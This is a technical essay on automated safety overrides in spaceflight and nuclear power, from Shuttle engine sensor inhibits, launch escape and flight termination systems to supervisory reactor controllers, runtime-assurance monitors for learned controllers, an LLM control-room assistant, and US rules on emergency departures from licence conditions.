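A few seconds after Challenger passed that point, a sensor on engine 3 began to behave like the ones on engine 1. Three of the six fuel-pump sensors had now gone wrong. Howard called "limits to inhibit", Lacefield repeated it, an astronaut in mission control radioed it to Challenger, and the crew set the switch.

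Engine 3 might have kept running without the inhibit. The newsletter says the engine's remaining sensor had come close to the redline, but NASA's mission report says it stayed within its limits, in which case it would not have triggered a shutdown. Howard couldn't have known that the reading would stay within limits for the remaining minute and a half. The inhibit was still risky, because if the engine had really overheated, shutting it down would have required the same chain of voice calls, which takes several seconds, and the engine might have failed first.

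Howard's advantage over the engine controller was mostly that Howard had more information. The controller had the readings from its own engine, while Howard could see that the same type of sensor was failing on two engines and knew what losing another engine would mean at that point in the climb. Software could have made the same comparison. The ground computer was already calculating the abort options, but it wasn't connected to the engine controllers.

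### What the false stop cost

When Challenger's engines cut off, the Shuttle was about 34 metres per second short of its target speed. It reached an orbit of 265 by 200 km, then used three more burns to climb to about 315 km. NASA added a day to the mission, and Challenger landed on August 6. The scientists reported meeting at least half their objectives, and many reported 90% or more. One experiment got only four of its eight planned engine burns in orbit because the abort had used up propellant. The fuel tank fell in the ocean about 3,800 km from the predicted point, according to preliminary data.

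The manufacturer had known about the sensor problem for almost two years. The sensors used thin platinum wire so that they would respond quickly, but workers joined the parts with molten alloy at about 1,970 °F, which was hot enough to make the wire brittle. The Los Angeles Times reported that three sensors had failed on earlier launches, though never two at once. A redesigned version, assembled at 1,800 °F, was ready for the next Shuttle flight.

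Those earlier failures show how misleading it is to treat such sensors as independent. Eighteen flights with 12 of these sensors each make 216 chances to fail, and three failures give a rate of about 1.4%. If failures were independent, the chance of losing at least three of the six fuel-pump sensors on one flight would be

$$P \approx \binom{6}{3}(0.014)^3 \approx 5 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 1 in 19,000 flights. It happened on the nineteenth. As with the trip breakers at Salem, having a spare was little help when the spare had the same defect.

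### Getting the crew away

A crewed rocket needs an escape system because in some failures only the capsule is worth saving. Prokop and colleagues report that NASA requires SLS crews to be able to abort at any point from the launch pad to orbit. At a minimum, this must cover a complete loss of thrust and a loss of control over the rocket's orientation or path. Engineers choose the exact abort triggers by weighing the lives they would save against the missions they would end unnecessarily.

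The automatic system can start an escape, but NASA also requires that ground controllers be able to order one, reasoning that they and the crew will probably have more data than the system does.

Orion, the capsule that flies on SLS, has a tower on top with a motor that produces 400,000 pounds of thrust and pulls the capsule off the rocket. The motor has to be that powerful because SLS has two solid-fuel boosters, which can't be switched off once lit, so the capsule may have to outrun a rocket that is still accelerating. NASA says the capsule can do this. SLS drops the tower a little over three minutes into the flight, and after that Orion would use its own engines to get away.

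SpaceX's Crew Dragon uses eight engines in the capsule's sides, rather than a tower, to escape from its rocket. The engines stay with the capsule to orbit. The rocket, Falcon 9, burns only liquid fuel, so its engines can shut down as the capsule leaves. SpaceX tested the escape in flight in January 2020 with nobody aboard. Dragon escaped about a minute and a half after launch, and the rocket broke up behind it.

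An escape is violent and can't be undone, so designers have to decide when the automatic triggers should be active. A Soviet accident showed how dangerous it can be to leave them active after a launch has been called off.

### The Soyuz accident of December 1966

On December 14, 1966, the Soviet Union tried to launch an uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft from Baikonur. The engines began to ignite, but the diagnostic system detected a problem in one booster, later traced to a faulty oxygen valve, and stopped the launch. Water put out the remaining flames. The shutdown sequence then turned off the rocket's flight control system and most of its other equipment.

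According to RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse*, the rocket looked stable, so launch personnel and several senior officials then left the bunker and walked to the pad. Workers began preparing to drain the fuel, and the arms of the service tower started to rise around the rocket.

The rocket's gyroscopes had lost power but were still spinning under their own momentum, and could do so for 40 minutes. The escape system still had power because it was meant to save a crew on the pad as well as in flight. It fired when the gyroscopes indicated that the rocket had tilted too far from its planned direction.

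A spinning gyroscope keeps pointing the same way in space, while the pad turns with the Earth. The Earth rotates by a quarter of a degree a minute, so after $t$ minutes the two have moved apart by up to

$$\theta = 0.25\,t$$

The escape system fired about 27 minutes after the failed launch, although the rocket had not moved. Earth rotates about 6.75 degrees in that time, which fits well with the trigger angle of about seven degrees given in one of the early theories about the accident.

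The escape motor lifted the capsule off, and it landed unharmed by parachute. But 32 small explosive charges had cut the spacecraft in two, severing pipes full of flammable coolant, and pumps kept feeding coolant into the fire. The flames reached the spacecraft's hydrogen peroxide tanks and then the rocket's main tanks. People had about two minutes to run before the larger explosions began.

Three people died. Major Leonid Korostylev sheltered behind a concrete wall at the edge of the pad and suffocated. Two conscripts who had gone in to check the passages under the pad were overcome by vapours and died the next day.

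A test of the escape system three days earlier had caused a similar coolant fire. It didn't spread, because the test spacecraft's peroxide tanks were empty and its pumps weren't running. The engineers thought an escape from the pad was very unlikely, and with a launch days away they didn't investigate further.

The accident was a false stop, but the bigger failure was in the earlier shutdown. The design bureau had no procedure for protecting the escape rockets from an accidental command, so the sequence for making the rocket safe left the escape system armed, even though it was the most dangerous system still on. Engineers later planned to disarm the escape system remotely before anyone reconnected the rocket to the pad, and to block all in-flight emergency commands until the rocket signaled liftoff, a permissive like those used in reactors.

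If the flight triggers are blocked on the pad, an escape there must be started some other way. On September 26, 1983, fuel spilled and caught fire beneath a Soyuz about 90 seconds before launch, with two cosmonauts aboard. According to NASA, the fire burned through the wiring for the automatic escape system, and the crew tried to fire the system themselves but failed. Controllers triggered it ten seconds after the flames appeared, when the rocket was leaning by 20 degrees, and both cosmonauts survived. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the controllers sent the command by radio. The equivalent radio link had been out of order in 1966.

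### Deciding when to destroy a rocket

Flight termination protects people not involved in the launch. In the Apollo era, safety officers drew "destruct lines" on a map and tracked where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. *Moonport*, NASA's history of the Apollo launch sites, says the officers took no action as long as this impact point stayed inside the lines.

If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height $h$, climbing at speed $v_z$ and moving sideways at $v_x$, will fall for a time $T$ and land a distance $d$ away:

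$$T = \frac{v_z + \sqrt{v_z^2 + 2gh}}{g}, \qquad d = v_x T$$

If a rocket's engines shut down when it is 50 km up, climbing at 1 km a second and moving sideways at 1.5 km a second, it would hit the ground about 245 seconds later and 368 km away. One more second of thrust that adds 20 metres a second of sideways speed would move the impact point almost 5 km farther.

A safety officer has three to five seconds, including about 2.5 to decide, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. In 2.5 seconds the impact point in this example moves 12 km, so planners have to draw the lines that much further from any town. A rocket that strays only slightly may then cross a line and be lost unnecessarily. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development*, guidance for commercial launches, covers delays in hardware, software and communications as well as the officer's decision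 time. It also includes the principle that an abort should never increase risk, which breaking up a rocket directly above a city could do.

Flight termination is sometimes needed after the crew is lost. Challenger had no escape system that could have helped its crew when it broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Its two solid boosters flew out of the fireball still burning. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that the Air Force safety officer destroyed them 110 seconds after launch.

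### Automated flight termination

Falcon 9 now carries an automated system that determines whether to destroy the rocket in flight. Prokop and colleagues describe two sets of electronics, each with its own sensor inputs, and either can end the flight. Satellite navigation and motion sensors supply the rocket's position, speed and orientation. The system is functionally independent of the rocket, so an error in the guidance computer's position estimate can't spread to it.

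The software has three parts. NASA, the Air Force and DARPA developed the core, which evaluates the rules. SpaceX added a "wrapper" that connects the core to the rocket. The third part is a file of rules for the mission, loaded before each flight. Engineers assemble these rules from the types that human safety officers already used. No part of the software learns or creates new rules, so someone must write any exception for an unusual flight beforehand.

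The system ran on 13 Falcon 9 flights in "shadow mode", making decisions without being able to act on them. It became operational on February 19, 2017, and every Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy has used it since, including those that carry crews. SpaceX estimates that it halves the company's range-related costs. It also lets several boosters return for landing at the same time, which would be hard for a human officer to follow.

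Its stated reliability is 99.9% with 95% confidence, the same goal that NASA set for the Shuttle's radio-controlled system. To show this by testing alone, with no failures allowed, engineers would need $n$ tests such that

$$0.999^n \le 0.05$$

which works out at 2,995. Thirteen successful shadow flights would support a reliability of only about 79% at the same confidence. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from testing the parts and analysing the design.

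Even with correct software, flight termination can also fail if the explosive charges are too weak. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the uncrewed rocket lost control, and the company says its automated system started the termination. Elon Musk said the rocket then took about 40 seconds to break up. *Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023) reported that six months after the flight there was still no official public account of what had gone wrong. The charges were evidently too weak for such a large rocket, and SpaceX strengthened them before the next flight.

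### Protecting the crew from a false command

Flight termination software that works well on an uncrewed rocket can endanger astronauts. If the software on a satellite launcher suffers an error it can't recover from, destroying the rocket is usually safest for the public. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that such systems are designed this way, with many errors leading directly to destruction. On a crewed flight, no single fault should be able to trigger the rocket's destruction.

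Adding a backup unit roughly doubles the chance of destroying the rocket by mistake, because either unit can destroy it alone. Similarly, setting one reactor channel to "trip" makes false shutdowns more common.

Protection against false firing has to be inside each unit. A 2023 NASA bulletin calls for firing circuits that won't go off even after two faults, which means at least three barriers between the battery and the explosive. Prokop and colleagues describe the Falcon 9 system as designed to tolerate only one such fault, although NASA also required a separate review of catastrophic failures for crewed flights.

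The barriers need monitoring in flight, because a barrier that fails unnoticed gives no protection. The military ranges require this monitoring only on the ground, because an accidental firing in flight endangers neither the public nor the launch workers, but that reasoning leaves out the crew.

### How long to wait before the explosion

NASA's standard for crewed spacecraft requires the crew's escape to start automatically when a destruct command reaches the rocket, with the explosion following only after an "adequate time delay". The standard does not specify how long the delay should be. The Mercury-Redstone, which carried the first American into space in 1961, used three seconds. The delays for Orion and Crew Dragon do not seem to be public.

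The delay has to be long enough for the capsule to get clear of the debris. If it pulls ahead of the rocket with a relative acceleration $a$, the gap after $t$ seconds is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

At an illustrative acceleration of 80 metres per second squared, about eight times gravity, the gap is 40 metres after one second and 360 metres after three, so a short extra wait widens it considerably.

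Waiting also increases the risk to people on the ground. In the earlier example, three more seconds of thrust would move the impact point another 15 km. Cutting the engines first avoids this, since the impact point hardly moves once thrust stops. On Apollo, the safety officers' first signal shut off the engines and armed the explosives, and a second signal set them off after a built-in delay. Falcon 9's liquid engines allow the same approach. SLS can't do this for roughly the first two minutes of flight, because its solid boosters keep producing thrust until the charges split them open. A long delay is therefore most dangerous to people on the ground during this period, when the rocket is closest to the Florida coast.

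During the launch of Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, safety officers on the ground were responsible for deciding whether to trigger the SLS rocket's termination system by radio. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) puts such systems under the control of the range's safety staff, and the organisation launching the rocket can't activate one without their approval. IBTimes UK's *NASA Artemis II Delayed* reports that if the rocket had veered off course, the escape tower would have pulled Orion clear before the charges went off.

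During the Artemis II countdown, the crew's escape system also became available before the flight termination system was armed. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) lists the escape system as available 5 minutes 20 seconds before liftoff and the termination system as armed 50 seconds later. The crew therefore had an automatic way off the rocket whenever the termination system was armed on the pad.

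Both systems had problems that afternoon. At 5 p.m. the range reported a problem with its link to the termination system, and NASA would not launch without assurance that the link worked. Engineers devised a test and cleared the problem by 5:15. A temperature sensor on a battery in the escape tower was also reading high. Engineers decided that the sensor was probably wrong and the battery was fine. Howard had made a similar judgment about engine 3 in 1985, but these engineers had time to discuss it because the rocket was still on the ground. Artemis II lifted off at 6:35 p.m.

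## Controllers that choose among procedures, from fixed logic to language models

Flight termination software applies rules that people wrote before launch. A supervisory controller has more freedom. It may run one shutdown procedure instead of another, skip steps, or reduce power early enough to avoid a trip. To do this, it needs procedures that software can follow and a way to compare them.

### Procedures that software can follow

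People on the ground and aboard the International Space Station work from procedures written for human readers. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) describes a 19-page procedure for starting the station's air-cleaning equipment. In the first step, the reader goes through several screens to find a power switch, closes it and checks that the display confirms the change.

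Their alternative, the Procedure Representation Language, stores the same steps along with the information that software needs to carry them out. A whole procedure or a single step can have five kinds of condition:

| Condition | When the software checks it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start condition | Before starting | The software waits |
| Precondition | Once the start condition is true | The procedure fails immediately |
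| Invariant condition | Throughout | The procedure fails |
| End condition | Throughout | The procedure continues until it is true |
| Postcondition | After finishing | The procedure counts as failed |

A step can also end in a branch, which sends the software to another step or out of the procedure, depending on a reading.

One example comes from a water-recycling machine that NASA was about to test. Before startup, coolant must be flowing, the vacuum pressure must be normal and the feed tank must be full. The startup procedure then calls several smaller ones. One of these fills a cooling loop. It applies a vacuum, opens two valves, waits until the loop is full and closes the water valve. If this takes more than 60 seconds, the procedure aborts.

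In this simplified version, a slow fill would cause an abort before the software reached the instruction to close the valve. Water would keep flowing unless another procedure or device stopped it. NEAR's engineers made a similar mistake when they left a command out of the sequence that ran after an aborted burn. Each way of exiting a procedure needs its own steps to leave the equipment safe.

A controller can also misinterpret the order of steps. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, notes that the equipment requires some orderings, such as closing an isolation valve before opening a flow valve, while others are used only because people find them easier to learn. The station's procedures don't record which reason applies, and crews learn it in training. A controller that skips or reorders steps would need this information in writing.

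### Choosing which steps run automatically

In Schreckenghost and colleagues' system, whoever writes a procedure marks each instruction as manual, automated or mixed. Some instructions must stay manual because no sensor can confirm that they worked, or because flight rules leave the decision to a person. For mixed instructions, the user chooses one of three settings before the procedure starts: a person carries out the instruction, the software does, or the software does after a person consents.

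The procedure already contains both the manual and the automatic method, so NASA would not have to recertify it each time someone changed a setting. If a person refuses consent, the software exits the procedure. That may be fine during a repair, but halfway through a shutdown it could leave equipment in a worse condition than if the shutdown had finished or never started.

The team tried the system on a detailed simulation of the station in which a power switch tripped unexpectedly. They ran the diagnostic procedure once with every step manual and once with some steps automatic, to see whether users could change the settings without rewriting the procedure. They did not test whether users would choose good settings. They left responses needed within milliseconds to the spacecraft's flight software, so this approach is better suited to a Mars crew that has minutes to respond than to controlling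 a rocket engine.

### A state machine for startup and shutdown

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has produced several designs for supervisory control of reactors. *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019) describes one of them, a three-layer system for a planned small, helium-cooled reactor with a 3D-printed core. The lowest layer uses ordinary feedback control, such as moving control rods to hold power steady. The middle layer moves the plant between operating modes, including startup and shutdown. The top layer would search through possible courses of action, but the designers had not decided how it would work.

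The middle layer is a finite-state machine, a fixed list of states and the events that move the system between them. Cetiner and Ramuhalli illustrate this with a pump, a valve and a simple controller. The pump is on or off, and the valve is open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The controller repeats a cycle of four commands: open the valve, start the pump, stop the pump, close the valve. That gives 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, but the system can reach only 12 of them.

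Engineers can examine all 12 in advance. While the pump is off, the sensors show no pressure and no flow, whether the valve is open or closed. Once the pump starts, pressure without flow means the valve is stuck closed. The two sensors never reveal a valve stuck open in this cycle, because it gives the same readings as one that opened normally, and the pump has always stopped by the time the controller tries to close it. A designer who saw this could add a position sensor or a test with the pump running.

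The same kind of analysis can find deadlocks, in which the software reaches a state it can't leave, and livelocks, in which it cycles endlessly among a few states. This is a major advantage over learned controllers, which usually have far too many possible states to list.

The design also classifies the supervisory controller as non-safety equipment and requires it to stay separate from safety equipment. The controller may not perform a safety function, interfere with one, or override an operator's command. When the protection system acts, interlocks disable the controller so that it can't disturb the trip. The controller can shut the reactor down through the normal procedure, but it can't prevent or delay a trip.

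### Ranking the alternatives to a trip

When a reactor is the main source of power for a remote town or base, a trip can leave it short of electricity. Wood, Upadhyaya and Floyd (2017), in *An autonomous control framework for advanced reactors*, argue that an autonomous controller should therefore stop faults from getting worse and reduce the need for shutdowns. They propose a limitation system, similar in purpose to the German ones, that would override control actions that take the plant outside analysed conditions and would reduce power to a safe low level. At the time, no operating nuclear plant had autonomous control of this kind.

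Designers could try to write down the right response to every fault in a table. Cetiner, Muhlheim and colleagues (2014), in *Development of an Automated Decision-Making Tool for Supervisory Control System*, show why this soon becomes impractical. The risk analysis for the AP600, a Westinghouse reactor design, covered 1,341 component failures. The number of ways to have one component failed and another out for maintenance is

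$$\binom{1341}{2} = \frac{1341 \times 1340}{2} = 898{,}470$$

and each would need its own rule. That figure leaves out partly worn components and different power levels.

Their controller would instead work out its options when a fault occurred, using two standard risk analysis tools. A fault tree gives the probability that some combination of failures will disable a piece of equipment. An event tree traces what happens next as each response succeeds or fails. The controller would update both with the plant's current condition and look for paths that avoid a trip.

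Every action in the 2014 design must stay within the plant's operating procedures and limits. The controller therefore acts before any rule requires a shutdown, so reducing power at that point is not an override.

*Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making for an ALMR PRISM* (Cetiner, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2016) divides plant conditions into three regions. In the normal region, ordinary feedback control is enough. In the degraded region around it, the supervisory controller tries to return the plant to normal. Beyond the trip setpoints, the protection system takes over and the supervisory controller has no role.

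### One decision worked through

PRISM is a design for a power plant in which three sodium-cooled reactors supply steam to one turbine. Cetiner, Muhlheim and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory Control System for Multi-Modular Advanced Reactors*, simulated a fault in the valve that admits steam to the turbine. The valve drifted towards closed and cut the steam flow by about 25%, so the reactors were making more heat than the turbine could use. Using a model that let the controller adjust two of the three reactors, the software found five options:

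| Option | Likelihood of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | 1.0 | The reactors trip |
| 2. Shut down reactor 1 in a controlled way | 0.8999 | 50% power |
| 3. Reduce feedwater, then reduce power | 0.8902 | Reduced power |
| 4. Send some steam around the turbine, reduce power, then close the bypass | 0.887 | Reduced power |
| 5. Move the faulty valve back | 0.1 | Full power |

A controller that chose by likelihood alone would do nothing, because that option is certain to produce its outcome, a reactor trip. The researchers therefore compared options 3 and 4 by simulating an hour of each and scoring how close the plant came to its limits.

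To produce a score, the method first converts each reading to a number $x$ that runs from 0 to 1 across its permitted range. It then applies a bell-shaped curve:

$$u(x) = a\,e^{-(x-0.5)^2/2\sigma^2} - b$$

In the researchers' example, $\sigma = 0.15$, $a \approx 2.17$ and $b \approx 1.17$. The score is 1 in the middle of the range and 0 at the edges of the normal band ($x = 1/3$ and $x = 2/3$). It is negative outside the band, falling to about −1.16 at either end of the permitted range. For each reading, the controller uses the lowest score from the hour.

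| Lowest score | Option 3, reactor 1 | Option 3, reactor 2 | Option 4, reactor 1 | Option 4, reactor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature leaving the core | −0.0541 | 0.8601 | 0.0334 | 0.9707 |
| Temperature of the cold sodium pool | 0.0330 | −0.1762 | 0.3763 | 0.5519 |
| Steam pressure | −0.1825 | −0.1825 | 0.4247 | 0.4247 |
| Water level in the steam drum | 0.1851 | 0.1851 | 0.5744 | 0.5744 |
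| Average | −0.0047 | 0.1716 | 0.3522 | 0.6304 |

Adding the averages for the two reactors gives 0.1670 for option 3 and 0.9826 for option 4. The controller chose option 4, although it was slightly less likely to succeed. The method's general formula also weights each score by its option's likelihood of success, which would give about 0.149 and 0.872 and leave option 4 ahead. The main physical difference was steam pressure, which rose from 66 bar to almost 84 bar under option 3 but only to about 76 bar under option 4.

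The simulation had no steam relief valves, which might have opened at the higher pressure, and it did not model whether the rapid fall in power would trip the turbine. Either event could have changed the result. The simulation also supplied only four of the nine readings the researchers wanted to score.

A more basic weakness is that an average lets good readings make up for a dangerous one. Suppose an option took one reading all the way to its trip setpoint and kept the other three perfect. With the example curve, its average would be

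$$\frac{-1.16 + 1 + 1 + 1}{4} \approx 0.46$$

This is better than the 0.35 that reactor 1 scored under the winning option, so the controller could prefer an option that trips the reactor. A designer could prevent this by having the controller first reject any option that crosses a limit and then score the rest.

### Letting an unproven controller act

Engineers can test a scoring formula like this one much more easily than a large neural network. One way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify is to back it up with a simpler one. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) traces this arrangement to Simplex, an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. The advanced controller normally runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a simple, verified backup when the system nears the edge of its safe range. Engineers have since adapted the idea for aircraft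 and spacecraft under the name runtime assurance.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. If $R$ is the set of conditions from which the backup can keep the system within its limits, the advanced controller may continue only while

$$\text{Reach}(x, \Delta t) \subseteq R$$

Here $x$ is the current condition, and $\text{Reach}(x, \Delta t)$ is the set of all conditions the system could reach before the next check, whatever the advanced controller does.

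For a single temperature $T$ with an upper limit $L$, the rule becomes

$$T + r(\Delta t + t_b) + h < L$$

where $r$ is the fastest possible rise, $t_b$ is the time the backup needs to take effect, and $h$ is the further rise from heat already stored in the equipment. Take an illustrative limit of 500 °C, a fastest rise of 2 °C a second, a check every second, four seconds for the backup and 10 °C of stored heat. The monitor must then switch at 480 °C. Below that, it doesn't matter for this limit whether the advanced controller is brilliant or badly wrong.

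The guarantee depends on the numbers being right. If a fault heated the equipment at 5 °C a second, the switch would come too late, and a stuck thermometer might prevent it altogether. The monitor also protects only against dangers for which its designers set limits.

The hardest requirement to meet is a working backup. A rocket halfway through its climb may not have one. At Chernobyl the backup was the reactor trip, which became less safe as the operators withdrew control rods. A monitor that tracked only power and temperature would not have detected that the set $R$ was shrinking.

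### A language model in the control room

Runtime assurance assumes that the advanced controller can move equipment. The assistant that Xiao and colleagues tested on the HTR-PM600 simulator can, on its own, at most help an operator find the right screen. For anything more important, it must suggest the action, explain the risk, and get the operator's approval.

In the assistant, a neural network reads 33 plant measurements and identifies the fault. Another component matches the written procedure to buttons and displays, which gives a language model less room to invent steps. A simulated operator estimates how long the work will take, and a language model estimates how likely a person is to make a mistake. A "safety gate" combines these estimates to set how much help the assistant may give.

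For the time estimate, the researchers use a curve on which the chance of running out of time is

$$P_t = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t_{\text{available}}/m)}{0.28}\right)$$

where $m$ is the median time for the task and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution. If a task usually takes ten minutes, an operator with 15 minutes available has about a 7% chance of running out of time. With 20 minutes, the chance falls to about 0.7%.

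According to the paper, the simulated operator's timings closely matched the participants' recorded mouse movements. The evidence is thin, however, and supports the assistant's estimates of workload and time more than it supports the gate. The paper mentions three students in its description of the method but six in its discussion, and its results don't include how often the gate stopped a bad suggestion.

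One of the gate's inputs comes from a language model, so an error by that model could make a risky suggestion look safe. A Simplex monitor would avoid this by using separate, simpler software. The gate also requires approval when it detects that the operator is overloaded, which adds to that person's workload.

Speed is another limit, because the language model's risk estimate can take up to 150 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for the crew with 45 minutes to respond to a loss of feedwater, but it would use almost a fifth of the 13 minutes available to a crew that waited for the automatic trip.

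### GURU's three tiers

MSBAI, a Los Angeles company, designed GURU to give software more authority than this. One proposed use is a transportable reactor producing roughly 100 kilowatts of heat, with no crew on site and a radio link that might fail. A remote supervisor could intervene or shut the reactor down, but would not approve each action.

The reactor's power depends on control drums, which are cylinders around the core that absorb neutrons on one side and reflect them on the other. Grosvenor and colleagues divide authority over the drums among three tiers:

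| Tier | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Learned models | Propose and rank drum movements | Send a command directly to the drums |
| Comparison with live readings | Demote a proposal when the model's predictions no longer match the plant | Approve a proposal |
| Validated physics calculations | Veto any movement that would break a limit | Trade one limit against another |

The physics tier would run about 100 variations of each proposed action before a command reached the drums. Its limits cover the strength of the chain reaction, fuel temperature and the heat pipes that cool the core. A high rank from the learned models can't make up for breaking any of these limits, which avoids the problem with averages in the Oak Ridge example. If the plant leaves the range where the physics calculations are valid, conventional protection takes over and the software alerts the supervisor.

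In another GURU project, a simulation of aircraft teams, the software weighed the distance between aircraft against other factors. Further training raised the share of successful missions from 56.1% to 69.5%, but it also raised the share of runs with a collision from 2.1% to 3.9%. The researchers say that separation needs to become a hard limit with an independent check.

Passing 100 simulations would still be limited evidence. The variations all come from the same physics model and would share its mistakes. Even if they were a random sample of everything that could happen, 100 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

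So far the reactor work exists only in simulation. A prototype controller tries many sequences of drum movements on a simplified reactor model, applies the first movement of the best sequence, and repeats. The gate that would reject unsafe proposals is still a research goal. The design is more convincing than NuHF-Claw's because its deciding tier doesn't depend on a learned model, but nobody has shown that this tier works.

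### Tests on real equipment

In May 1999, planning software called Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for an experiment that included simulated faults. NASA had launched the spacecraft in October 1998 to test risky new technology, including Remote Agent, which Wood and colleagues describe as an artificial intelligence system for planning and carrying out activities on board.

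On the second day, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule because two parts of its software were each waiting for the other. Engineers look for this kind of deadlock in finite-state machines. Ground controllers ended the run, and Remote Agent met its remaining goals in a shorter run later that week. The failure did little harm, but the same deadlock during a braking burn could have ended the mission.

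Learned controllers have also begun to operate in orbit. On October 30, 2025, researchers at the University of Würzburg used a neural network trained in simulation to turn a small satellite called InnoCube.

Purdue University tested remote automatic power control on a real reactor in September 2026. Regulating power is a much narrower job than choosing among shutdown procedures. Like the two spacecraft experiments, the test did not show how a controller would perform if it had to decide whether to delay a required shutdown.

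### Faults missing from the training data

The main objection to a learned controller is that it may confidently misjudge a situation that was not in its training data. Serious accidents are rare, so most training examples have to come from simulations, which contain only the faults that somebody thought to include. A simulation could easily have left out details like the misleading water level at Three Mile Island or the fail-safe valves at Fukushima.

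GURU's second tier is meant to catch such cases by detecting when predictions stop matching the readings. In an early test, a network trained only on normal data from a simulated reactor gave higher anomaly scores when researchers added disturbances. But the results depended heavily on how they calculated the score, even with the same network. A stuck gauge could also go undetected, because a reading that never changes is easy to predict.

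Supporters of learned control reply that the protection system stays separate. If the controller makes a bad choice, the reactor reaches a setpoint and trips as it would have done anyway. This is a good answer for some overrides and a poor one for others:

| What the controller does | Result if it is wrong | Does separate protection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders an early stop | A false stop | It isn't needed in most reactors, and can't help a crew that depends on the power |
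| Reduces power to avoid a trip | The fault may get worse until a setpoint is reached | Yes, if the trip still works |
| Holds off a stop that only the written rules require | The plant keeps running in a condition the rules forbid | Only if a setpoint covers the danger in time |
| Blocks the trip | The danger continues | No, because the protection is no longer separate |

Even in the second case, a bad controller makes the plant less safe, although separate protection limits the damage. At the earlier illustrative rate of about 500 missed stops per million real demands, a plant that needs one trip a year would miss one about every 2,000 years. If a bad controller caused the plant to need ten trips a year, it would miss one about every 200 years.

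The third case is the most troublesome because nothing has visibly failed. Chernobyl's limit on control rods was a rule of this kind. A learned controller could break such a rule while keeping every measured quantity below its setpoint. The Oak Ridge method would not necessarily discourage this, since it scores the distance to trip setpoints, not to actual damage. Its designers note that the same tools could calculate the risk of core damage, which would be a better measure here, though harder to estimate quickly.

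This inequality expresses the lesson of Chernobyl, that a delayed stop must still work when it comes:

$$t_{\text{hold}} + t_{\text{stop}} + t_{\text{margin}} < T_{\text{stop}}$$

The left side adds the length of the delay, the time a stop takes and a margin for error. $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the time left before a stop would no longer be effective. If a tank will run dry in 20 minutes, a stop takes five minutes and the margin is five minutes, the delay must be less than ten minutes. The software should keep recalculating $T_{\text{stop}}$, because the tank may start draining faster.

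A learned controller could request the delay, but simple, verified software with its own sensors should check the inequality and end the delay automatically when the inequality no longer holds. The check would then be a permissive, much like those IEEE 603 requires for operating bypasses. It would not help with a danger that nobody can measure or predict, and in that case shutting down is safer for most reactors.

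A learned controller in charge of a spacecraft manoeuvre like Cassini's arrival at Saturn would need a separate backup system that could finish the burn, not just stop everything.

### The US regulator's position

In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment of gaps in its rules for AI. As Grosvenor and colleagues describe it, physics-based models are expected in roles that matter for safety. The assessment also lists several weaknesses of AI, including trouble with inputs that are rare or differ from the training data, reasoning that people can't inspect, and no reliable way to tell whether an answer is correct. The assessment is not a regulation, so it does not approve or ban any particular controller.

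The position has changed somewhat since then. The NRC anticipated autonomous operation in its proposed microreactor rule of May 2026. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 set standards for AI in national security, which could matter for military reactors. It calls for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

A 2026 study that Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the NRC's research office treats software faults as the main shared cause of failure in digital control systems, and lists diversity as one of the established defences. Citing this study, Grosvenor and colleagues say that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a fault, and conclude that a learned controller's average accuracy can't be the basis for calling a reactor safe. A controller that responded correctly to 9,999 of 10,000 simulated faults could still make the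 same mistake in every reactor that ran it, the first time the remaining fault occurred.

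## Who may authorise a departure from the rules in an emergency

Engineers can write many overrides into a procedure or protection system in advance, and once the regulator has approved them, nobody needs further permission to use them. But an emergency may require an action that nobody wrote down and that the plant's licence forbids. In the United States, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) set out when a reactor's operators may take such an action. NASA gives comparable authority to flight directors and spacecraft commanders, so in both cases a person makes the decision.

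### The reactor rule, condition by condition

A reactor's licence conditions and technical specifications are legally binding, and some of them require a shutdown by a deadline. Under the standard specifications for Westinghouse plants, if a plant is outside its permitted conditions and no remedy is listed, operators must begin preparing to shut down within an hour, end the chain reaction within 7 hours and cool the reactor below 200 °F (93 °C) within 37 hours. A controller that kept the plant at power into the eighth hour would be delaying a required shutdown.

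Paragraph (x) lets the licensee, the company that holds the licence, depart from these requirements in an emergency. Paragraph (y) covers who must approve. Taylor (1990), in *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking (PRM-50-50) Requesting Rescission of 10 CFR 50.54*, a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, summarises both. The examples in this table are illustrative:

| Condition | A departure that would fail it |
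|---|---|
| There is an emergency | Skipping a required test on an ordinary day because staff are busy |
| The action is reasonable | Turning off all emergency cooling because of a small leak |
| Protecting public health and safety requires the action immediately | Running past a shutdown deadline to save the turbine |
| No permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent | Blocking a trip when tripping would protect people just as well |
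| At least a licensed senior operator approves before the action | Acting first and asking the senior operator afterwards |

The third condition excludes most commercial reasons for keeping a reactor running, since lost revenue is not a danger to the public. The fourth depends on what the crew can work out at the time, so a departure is still lawful even if an engineer finds a permitted alternative the next morning, as long as it wasn't apparent during the emergency.

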